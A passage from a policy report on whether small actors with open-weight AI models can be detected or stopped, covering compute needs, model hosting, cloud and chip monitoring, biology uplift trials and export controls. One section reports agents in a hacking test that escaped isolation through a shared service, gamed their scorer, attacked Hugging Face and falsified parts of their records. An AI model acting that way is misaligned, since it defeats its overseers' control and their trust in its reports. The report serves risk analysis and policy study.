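This matters most for work that many agents can share, such as searching software for flaws. Suppose one agent would need 10,000 days to find a serious flaw in a widely used program. The small actor's agents would find one every 25 days. The large developer's agents would find 625 a day until they ran out, so the developer could help to fix most of them before the small actor found any. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers could use their chips for defence in this way even if their models were hardly better than everyone else's. But an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed.

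More copies of an AI agent help less when the work has to happen in sequence. Cells in a laboratory dish, for example, take days to grow no matter how many agents work on the experiment.

A small actor could also steal computing power, but even the two million hijacked TV boxes mentioned earlier would add only about as much as 40 H100s.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which is another reason to worry about large developers. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings.

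On 8 July, OpenAI started a hacking test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same service to install software, and some noticed traces of other agents there. They turned the service into a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

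Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They looked for ways to trick the scoring program instead, and soon worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

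Scale helped the agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that started the message board was running low on computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more. The successor then gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own results at risk.

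OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Testing only the models that developers plan to release would therefore miss some of the danger from frontier models.

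The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and studied only about a week of events. They relied heavily on AI tools to read some 1,300 very long records, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records examined. The outline of the attack is clear, but the agents' motives are less certain.

Before the Hugging Face attack, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already rated several incidents by how far the agents exceeded their instructions and how much they did to hide it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the investigator Ajeya Cotra wrote that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot".

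The attack is strong evidence that frontier projects are dangerous, but it gives little reason to think small ones are safe. Under the assumptions above, 64 chips could run more than half of the attack's 700 agents. A small actor mainly lacks a model as capable as OpenAI's prototype, and open-weight developers may release one within months.

### Which harms depend on being ahead or on scale

Large developers' advantages matter much more for some dangers than for others. In direct competition, a slightly better model can win most of the time. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where being slightly faster than a rival can be very profitable. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues make a similar exception to their claim that small models will catch up. A developer whose compute keeps growing could pull further ahead by looking for situations its opponents handle badly.

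Other dangers grow with the number of copies of a model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones as examples, but notes that an attacker might need very little compute to design a deadly pathogen.

| What the harm mainly requires | Examples | Protection from a small actor's disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A better model than the opponent's | Breaking into well-defended networks through unknown flaws; beating rivals in financial markets | Strong while the lag lasts |
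| Many copies | Mass surveillance; drone swarms; automating AI research | Strong, unless the actor gets far more chips |
| A model that is good enough, and a few copies | Voice fraud; extortion; making a known pathogen | Weak once such a model is available |

Hacking belongs in more than one row. An attacker may need a flaw that nobody else has found to break into a company that installs updates promptly, but can use a published flaw against a neglected server.

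### Harmful campaigns on ordinary hardware

Puri, a researcher at RAND, calculated how much computing four harmful campaigns based on real cases would need if AI generated the content. The first was a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. In the second, criminals posed as employees of the technology company Ubiquiti and got its staff to transfer more than $46 million. The other two were voice-cloning fraud, which requires a reply within a second or two, and sexual extortion with about 100,000 fake nude images.

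Puri measured the work that small text, image and speech models do on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and scaled it up to the size of each campaign. The upper estimates included a tenfold allowance for tasks the simulation left out, such as researching the victims. Even with that allowance, ten V100s would have been enough for any of the four campaigns, and ten can be bought second-hand for only thousands of dollars.

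Writing the tweets would take particularly little compute. At 100 tokens each, they total 6.5 million tokens, and a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. One H100 working at a tenth of the speed assumed earlier would finish in under three hours.

The simulation does not show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters might not be good enough, but cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. The simulation also assumes that the attacker has access to the company's email accounts, which may be the hardest part of the fraud. And it is hard to tell how much the original tweets affected the referendum.

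These campaigns can ruin lives and cost companies millions, but they are far from catastrophic. The result shows that a shortage of chips would not prevent them. Tighter restrictions on chips could hardly prevent them either, since Puri found that some ordinary scientific work uses much more computing than these campaigns do. The computing used for one protein study could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

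### Whether defenders use the delay

The lag protects people from hacking only if defenders use it to prepare. AISI points out that they can already do so with the best closed models. Gundlach and colleagues see a "governance window" in which trusted organisations can also learn to handle powerful models safely, though they warn that the lag lets a few groups accumulate power.

Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw in a program that runs on a million computers, and the program's maker publishes a fix at once. If a third of the remaining owners install it each month, about 88,000 computers are still vulnerable after six months, by which time an open-weight model may be able to exploit the flaw. The fix can also show attackers where to look, as it did in the Firefox test. The hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied exploited weaknesses that their victims could have fixed, so it would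 be optimistic to assume that most organisations will use the time well.

In biology, the same delay may give less protection. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. Puri adds that designing and releasing a biological weapon may be much easier than making a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

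A delay also gives only temporary protection from a type of AI that nobody can control. The leading developers might recognise the danger and decide not to use it. But as training gets cheaper, more people can build it, and one of them may be less careful.

### Many unlikely attempts

Each small actor may be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but there could be many of them. If 1,000 actors each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Five large developers would produce the same overall risk if each had an independent 18% chance.

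These numbers are only illustrations. Few people both want to kill on a massive scale and can try. With ten actors instead of 1,000, the probability of at least one success would be 1%.

The actors' chances of success are also not independent, because many small actors would depend on the same few open-weight models. If the best model gives wrong advice at a crucial step, everyone who relies on it may fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this model is good enough for the attack. If it is, each of the 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of success, and if it isn't, none of them can succeed. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the probability of at least one success falls from 63% to about 10%.

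The average number of successful attacks is the same in both cases. With a shared model, there are usually none, but if the model is good enough there are about ten. Ten attacks together could be harder for hospitals and investigators to cope with than a single attack.

New releases also create new opportunities. If five successive models each had an independent 10% chance of being good enough, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was. Anyone who had downloaded that model could keep using it. The real situation probably lies between full independence and complete reliance on one model, because the actors also differ in skill, money and access to materials.

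### A test of novices in a biology laboratory

All of these calculations depend on how much a model's knowledge helps a person carry out practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to spend eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

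The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

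The result surprised many experts. On average, forecasters had expected 27% of the people with AI to complete the main tasks and 12% of those without it.

Tests on computers had suggested a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. But a correct written answer is not enough for a successful experiment, which also takes steady hands and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

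The laboratory trial can't rule out a substantial benefit from AI, because so few people finished. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the main tasks. The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not have to combine the steps into a complete project. But it may have understated what AI can do. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, writes for METR (2026) that 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models spot mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

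The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and open-weight models have since overtaken them in general ability. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. For example, they recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Wrong advice was therefore part of what held the novices back, and newer models may no longer give it. Only another laboratory trial could show how much difference better advice makes.

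In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also doubt that inexperience offers much protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their view some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But about 94% of all participants did not complete the full set of main tasks.

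It is reasonable to expect harm to rise more slowly than laboratory skill, because an attacker also needs a motive, the right materials and a way to avoid being caught. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI in laboratory work, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This estimate is their judgement rather than a measured effect.

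Novices may also be the wrong people to study. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will make experts dangerous before it makes beginners dangerous, and that help for experts matters more. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can do parts of biological design work for people who could not do it themselves, and let experts test many more designs than before. A small group with one trained biologist and a good open-weight model could therefore be more dangerous than a much larger group of beginners. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

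## What signs could reveal a small project?

A biologist working with a few colleagues and an open-weight model would stay far below every compute threshold, but the group would still have to download the model from a website, rent or buy chips, and order laboratory supplies. Each supplier would see part of the project, the group's members would see more, and its victims would see the harm.

### Websites that host models

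In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, writes that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in July the site offered more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

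10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched more widely and counted 12,360 entries on the site that were connected with removing safeguards, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these were original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. A language model sorted the entries and nobody checked the results by hand, so the figures are approximate.

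Most of these models give little evidence of anyone's plans. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they are small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than Kimi K3. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. More than a third were general chatbots, and others wrote erotic stories or processed documents. 10a Labs classed 25% of the programs as openly malicious, such as those made for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. It concludes that these programs are a better guide to how people use the models than the models themselves.

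Hugging Face's rules leave much room for judgement. The *Hugging Face Content Policy*, as archived by ConductAtlas, a collection of company terms, prohibits content designed to break into or damage computers and content that generates malicious code. But a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for either. According to a later copy at ConductAtlas, uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse beforehand only for child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Another clause lets the company moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it could probably act against more of these models without rewriting its rules.

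In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, as well as an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro. A different uploader's version of GLM-5.3, described as built for offensive hacking, was also still available. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one and left the others.

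Removing a single model achieves little, because other users have repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so the site could reduce the supply faster by acting against those accounts than by pursuing more than 1,000 original producers. However, one of the three converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is uncensored. Action by one site can also move the problem to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users uploaded thousands of image models to Hugging Face after a rival site, Civitai, had banned them.

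Finding all the copies of a dangerous model is also a technical problem. It takes little computation to test whether one model descends from another, but Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to do this across a whole model-hosting site with current methods. Comparing all 3 million models with one another would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. Existing tests also work poorly on models with several ancestors. Developers could mark their models with a hidden watermark, but ordinary changes by users often remove current watermarks. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or similar methods in the documentation of ten widely downloaded models from 2025.

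The site's other checks serve different purposes. Its partner Protect AI scans files for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by the Australian regulator eSafety. The scan protects people who download a model from viruses, but does not test what the model will help with. Users can also report a model, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. A public discussion suits a dispute about content better than a criminal investigation.

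Monitoring public uploads intrudes little on privacy. But a group that modifies a model for its own use has no reason to publish it, so the site would have a record only of the original download. Screening everyone who downloads models would be far more intrusive and would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose ten of the 18 million users were preparing a serious attack, and a screening program flagged all ten along with 0.1% of everyone else. The list would have about 18,000 names, and only about one in 1,800 would belong to an attacker.

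Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase is not complete, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia still expected to close it in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will stay open to models from every developer, and says Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things. More money could pay for better moderation, but Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when more people use them.

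### Companies that rent out chips

Many small groups that want to use a large model will rent chips, because the two servers that Kimi K3 needs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the work takes, because they need this information to bill customers and catch fraud. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today, although each company can monitor only its own customers, not people who use their own chips.

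Identity checks would add the customer's name to the record. The cloud company would verify who the customer is, who owns the customer's business and what the chips will be used for, much as a bank checks someone opening an account. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, provided for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Ansari expects that a single company could run the checks without great technical difficulty, but says coordinating them across companies would be harder.

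To limit the burden, Egan and Heim have proposed that cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. This would not help detect small projects, because even a tenth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold takes about 690,000 chip-hours at the chip speed assumed earlier, while the fine-tuning example takes 40.

Cloud companies could instead check the identity of every customer, including a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. Police could then trace an attack back to a customer more easily, and some criminals might stay away. But identity checks would not show what a customer intends to do, and a startup about to train a misaligned model by accident would pass them without lying.

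Cloud companies can also try to recognise the kind of work a customer is doing. Researchers have trained programs to pick out AI training from measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use. On one data set, these programs were 95% accurate across ten types of model. Ansari notes that nobody was trying to fool the programs in that case, and that nobody has systematically tested them on customers who want to mislead the provider.

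Even a perfect method for recognizing AI training would do little to reveal a dangerous project, because training an AI model is legal and common. Training on the insecure code that can cause emergent misalignment would look almost identical on a power meter to training on secure code. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to read its customers' training data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. Many businesses would refuse to rent chips on those terms.

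Measuring a building's electricity use from outside is less intrusive but reveals even less. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day. A server with eight H100 chips draws around 10 kW. It would finish the fine-tuning example in five hours and use about 50 kWh, which is less than an average American home uses in two days.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are in a better position because they receive the requests themselves. Some criminals use such services, including Kriminal's operators and the hacker in Zhuhai. *Beyond Training* finds that most of the tools for monitoring model use already exist in commercial products. But it points out that reading individual requests intrudes on users much more than recording training runs does, and that the law on this is underdeveloped. The tools do not cover models that people run on their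 own hardware.

### Tracking the chips themselves

A registry of AI chips would also cover privately owned hardware. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is fairly feasible because so few factories make them. Chips already sold are much harder to find, especially smuggled ones, which may not appear in any formal records.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, so a chip registry could cover most of it without finding every owner. That is good enough for detecting a frontier training run but not for detecting small actors, because the few per cent it misses could include thousands of groups with one or two servers each. Some harmful projects, such as the campaigns that Puri simulated, would not need registered chips.

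Registering who owns chips also doesn't show how they are used. Engineers have therefore proposed building meters into the chips to count the operations they perform. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that developers use to find faults, but Ansari thinks they would be weak against a hostile owner. Ansari cites an estimate that more secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In the fine-tuning example, a meter couldn't distinguish training for customer service from training for fraud, because the total number of operations would be the same.

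Barnett writes that if a dangerous model were already in circulation, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. Inspectors would have to visit universities, hospitals and small companies as well as data centres.

### Methods designed for large projects

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed set of detection methods, which countries could use to check one another's compliance with an AI treaty. It proposes six largely independent layers, so that one might detect a violation that another missed. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

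They exclude smaller projects partly because checking them would mean intruding on small clusters and even home computers. They accept that this leaves a gap, since it is unclear whether someone has to run a frontier model on a large scale for it to be dangerous. In a footnote they consider which layers might work for small deployments:

| Layer | What it would observe | Prospects for a small deployment |
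|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip runs | Might work |
| Devices on network cables | Data passing between chips | Might work |
| Sensors such as power meters | Total computing done at a site | Unlikely, because small amounts fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Unlikely, because few people are involved |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Unlikely, for the same reason |
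| National intelligence | Informants, communications, computer systems | Unlikely, for the same reason |

Sensors can miss a small project at a large site. If a meter measures the computing at a site with 10,000 chips to within 1%, the margin of error is 100 chips, or a dozen servers. That hardly matters when looking for a frontier training run, but a dozen servers are more than enough to run Kimi K3.

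The two hopeful entries depend on encrypted weights, which open-weight models do not have. In the scheme Baker and colleagues have in mind, only chips with the right security features can run the encrypted model, so inspectors could know about every use. Once a developer has published the weights without encryption, any chip with enough memory can run them, including all those sold before such features existed. The method could therefore contain only models whose weights have not been released.

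### Reports from insiders

Unlike a power meter, a whistleblower can reveal a project's purpose. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology and intrude on nobody outside the project. But their success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If each member had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 informed staff would almost certainly be reported that year. With five people, the chance would be about 5%.

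This comparison may be too pessimistic about startups. In a company of five, everyone may understand the whole project, while most employees of a large developer see only their own part of a project. However, friends who founded a company together may be reluctant to report one another. Members of a criminal group also risk prison or revenge if they report a project, though police can offer them money or a lighter sentence.

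The law gives limited protection to employees of small firms who report risks. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but only at developers above its compute threshold. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report that their employer is breaking the law, so it may not help an employee of a startup that trains a risky model legally.

### Threat intelligence and police infiltration

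Security companies have found most of the known small actors by studying attacks, reading criminal forums and examining servers that hackers left open. This work focuses on people who have given some reason for suspicion, so it intrudes less on everyone else than general screening does. Its main weakness is that investigations usually start only once someone has launched or begun preparing an attack. Reports may then take months to appear, as they did for the groups CrowdStrike studied.

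Criminal services are easier to find early than tools a group builds only for its own use, because services have to advertise for customers. Sophos learned of Luciferus from an advertisement, before anyone had linked the service to a particular crime.

Police can go further by joining a market or taking it over. In 2017 the Dutch police secretly ran Hansa, an online drug market, for about a month and collected information on its buyers and sellers. A similar operation against a service like Luciferus could reveal what its customers ask for. The seller offers to train private models on a buyer's own data, so police might even learn of a dangerous model before it exists. If a customer supplied texts on growing viruses, for example, police would have the training data and know of the plan to train a model on it.

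Such operations take trained officers, months of work and usually a judge's approval. The police may also have to let a harmful service continue while they watch it, and they will read messages from customers who have committed no crime. They can investigate only a few targets this way. Intelligence agencies have wider powers, including intercepting communications and breaking into computers, but they too need a reason to look at one small group among thousands.

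### Decoys and victims

A decoy, or honeypot, is a computer that exists only to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so nearly every attempt is suspicious. Operators can learn which flaws attackers try to exploit and how they react to obstacles. An attacker that intelligently rewrites its commands within seconds may be an AI agent. Decoys are cheap and collect little information about innocent people.

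Decoy machines should work best against self-spreading systems, which have to attack many machines. If one in 500 of the machines that such a system attacked were a decoy, it would have an 86% chance of reaching at least one decoy after 1,000 attacks. The chance would be only 4% after 20 attacks, which is about the number of machines that the experimental worm infected on average. The decoys' operators would also have to distinguish this new kind of system from the automated programs that attack exposed computers all the time.

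A decoy cannot detect a model that nobody has yet connected to the internet, or one that only gives advice to a person. It will probably also miss an attack on one chosen company, in which case the victim may be the first to notice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected July's intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing, and a small startup would probably be even less likely to notice.

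### Synthetic DNA and other supplies

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice, and suppliers can watch for suspicious orders. Many companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and check whether the customer has a plausible reason to want such sequences. An order can therefore raise suspicion before anyone has been harmed, whichever AI model the customer used, and even if the customer used none.

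This kind of check covers a step missing from Hong and colleagues' trial, whose novices did not have to satisfy a supplier. A real attacker would need to get equipment and ingredients without alarming anyone.

Screening orders for sensitive goods is only moderately intrusive, because companies do not need to read anyone's conversations with a chatbot. Harmless research often involves parts of dangerous organisms, so a trained person has to review doubtful orders, which delays legitimate laboratories. Screening works only where suppliers do it, and it depends on knowing which sequences are dangerous. No equivalent check exists for hacking, fraud or propaganda, because the attacker needs nothing more unusual than a computer.

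### Why most warnings come late

Until someone uses it, a dangerous model is hard to distinguish from a harmless version of the same model. Both take up the same disk space and run on the same chips. Making the dangerous one can take no more than the routine fine-tuning that universities and small companies do all the time. The danger comes from the content of the training data and the owner's intentions, and outsiders usually see neither.

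Using a dangerous model, unlike developing one, involves other people. A hacker has to connect to a victim's network, a fraudster has to contact someone, and a terrorist group may have to buy supplies. These contacts leave records with people who have reason to complain or be suspicious. Finding a dangerous model before it is used would require that kind of evidence about a project that has not yet affected anyone.

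A small project may still be revealed if an uploader publishes the model, a buyer describes the plan to an undercover officer, or a member of the group talks. All three depend on someone choosing to tell others, so they are less likely to expose a small group that keeps to itself. None would help detect the problem at a startup that has not noticed that its model is misaligned.

The value of a late warning depends on the kind of harm. Hackers often fail before they succeed, as the agent in Zhuhai did twice in one session. A company that notices a failed attempt can still protect itself. With a biological weapon, a suspicious DNA order might be the last sign outsiders see before people fall ill.

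## What can preemption achieve against projects that cannot be found in time?

A small project usually becomes visible only when someone uses its model, so a government can rarely act against the project itself before then. It can instead restrict what such projects depend on, watch the whole population closely enough to find them anyway, or prepare so that an attack does less damage. Restrictions and surveillance both burden many people who have done nothing wrong.

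### Why deterrence works better on states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage, which could escalate from covert interference to strikes on data centres. A government that expects to lose a project this way has little reason to start it. The paper considers terrorists less predictable, so it recommends limiting what they can obtain. Governments would track AI chips, protect unreleased weights from theft and encourage safeguards on models offered to the public. The paper adds that deterrence between states requires keeping dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors.

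A threat deters someone if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. If police have a 5% chance of finding a small project in time, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain. A long prison sentence might deter a fraudster, but no penalty will deter someone who is prepared to die. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

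Fear of the police can even bring an attack forward. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, apparently in part to disrupt police raids it expected. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

Sabotage also achieves less against a small group. A large data centre takes years to replace, but a group that loses a rented server can rent another and download the model again. Attacking a server abroad could also start a dispute with a government that might have arrested the group if asked. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that even deterrence between states could lead to military escalation, and would probably slow AI development without stopping it for good.

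Companies are easier to deter because they have money and a reputation to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes presuming that developers are partly responsible when someone misuses their models to cause serious harm. This would give a startup a reason to test its model more carefully, although the tests might still miss a misalignment. The rule would matter most for the large developers that release weights, since they could pay damages and they decide what everyone else can download.

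### Acting before the weights are public

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing that model, but could not have withdrawn copies people had already downloaded.

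Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of AI chips as only difficult. If a developer has shared the weights with only a few people, authorities might still stop them from spreading. Acting before training is safer, because a finished model can leak even if its developer never releases it. To act that early, governments would need to know what developers are building, and Barnett suggests mandatory reporting and possibly inspectors who work permanently at the companies.

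Acting this early shifts the target of preemption from thousands of possible small projects to a handful of large companies. Governments usually also get some warning. British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 before its weights were due for release, but neither government had authority over its developer, a company in Beijing.

Every developer able to build such a model would have to keep its weights private. If there were six such developers and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all six would is only 53%. An international agreement would raise the odds, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals could reach one because none of them gains from arming terrorists. It notes that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. The paper proposes banning the release of weights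 for any model that matches an expert virologist.

The scope of such a ban is hard to define exactly. The version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI fine-tuned for biology beat human experts on one test and lost to them on another. Regulators would have to decide which test counted and fine-tune each model themselves to learn how capable an attacker could make it. A similar ban for hacking would probably come too late, because Kimi K3.1 Pro already matches a leading closed model from June 2026 on some tests.

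### China's draft export controls

China's government has more influence over open-weight releases than any other government, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. In July 2026 it held talks with AI companies about restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

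The draft rules that followed on 16 October were much milder. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies but exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences more or less as soon as a company files the paperwork, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

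The ministry warned that "non-state actors" might obtain AI that generates malicious code, and put that technology on the list of prohibited exports. AI that helps to find software flaws would need only an export licence. 谢 and 黄 do not report how the rules would treat a general model that can do both, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television said companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November.

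The draft is therefore stricter about transferring a restricted model to one foreign company than about publishing it for everyone. This is backwards for keeping dangerous models away from small actors, because the authorities can identify and question a foreign company. The exporter has to register who will receive the technology, but a developer that publishes weights can't know who will download them. Still, registration gives officials advance notice of a release, and they could later make the automatic licence depend on safety tests.

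Other countries cannot easily make up for lenient Chinese rules. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, people in Silicon Valley argued about whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) objects that everyone else could still download them. A ban would mainly stop law-abiding Americans, since a criminal could get a copy from a foreign website.

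### What restricting open weights would cost

Open-weight models have advantages that no closed service fully matches. AISI points out that users can run them without sending any data to the developer and adapt them to particular tasks. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records on its own computers. The developer also can't change or withdraw a model that a business depends on. Foreign customers of Anthropic saw the value of this in June 2026, when American export controls cut off their access to its two best models.

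Open weights also increase competition. Chinese models have won users abroad partly because they are cheaper, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and any hosting company can offer the same open model at a lower price. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even hobbyists can adapt these models to new uses.

Open weights also benefit safety research. Researchers needed access to the weights to find the internal pattern behind refusals and to test safeguards against fine-tuning. AISI says some of its safety research depends on such access. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

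Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop AI from spreading could make the world less safe. If only a few companies are allowed to own powerful models, those companies and their governments gain a great deal of power. Many businesses would also rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect all of those businesses. And a society that counts on keeping dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it may be badly prepared if a model leaks.

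These are good reasons not to ban open weights in general, but they are weaker against a narrow limit on the most dangerous models. Most hospitals and businesses don't need a model that can help make a virus, and could use an older or less capable one. Some researchers could study the restricted weights under supervision, but someone would have to choose them and might leave out independent critics of the developer. The limit might also grow over time, because each new model would be more capable and officials would rarely be blamed for being too cautious.

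### Limits on small clusters and efficiency research

If a dangerous model is already public, governments could try to control the hardware that runs it. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies instead. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres, where authorities could find them, and would still let small companies and universities use them. But it would not affect chips already sold, and it would make it harder for hospitals to keep their data on their own machines.

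Barnett also mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. This is meant to hinder training spread over many sites, but it would also affect which models people could run. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory. A limit at that level would keep Kimi K3, which needs at least 1.4 TB, off unmonitored clusters of AI chips. Kimi K2.5 needs only about 0.5 TB and would still fit. As smaller models became more capable, the limit would have to fall, and might eventually have to cover gaming computers.

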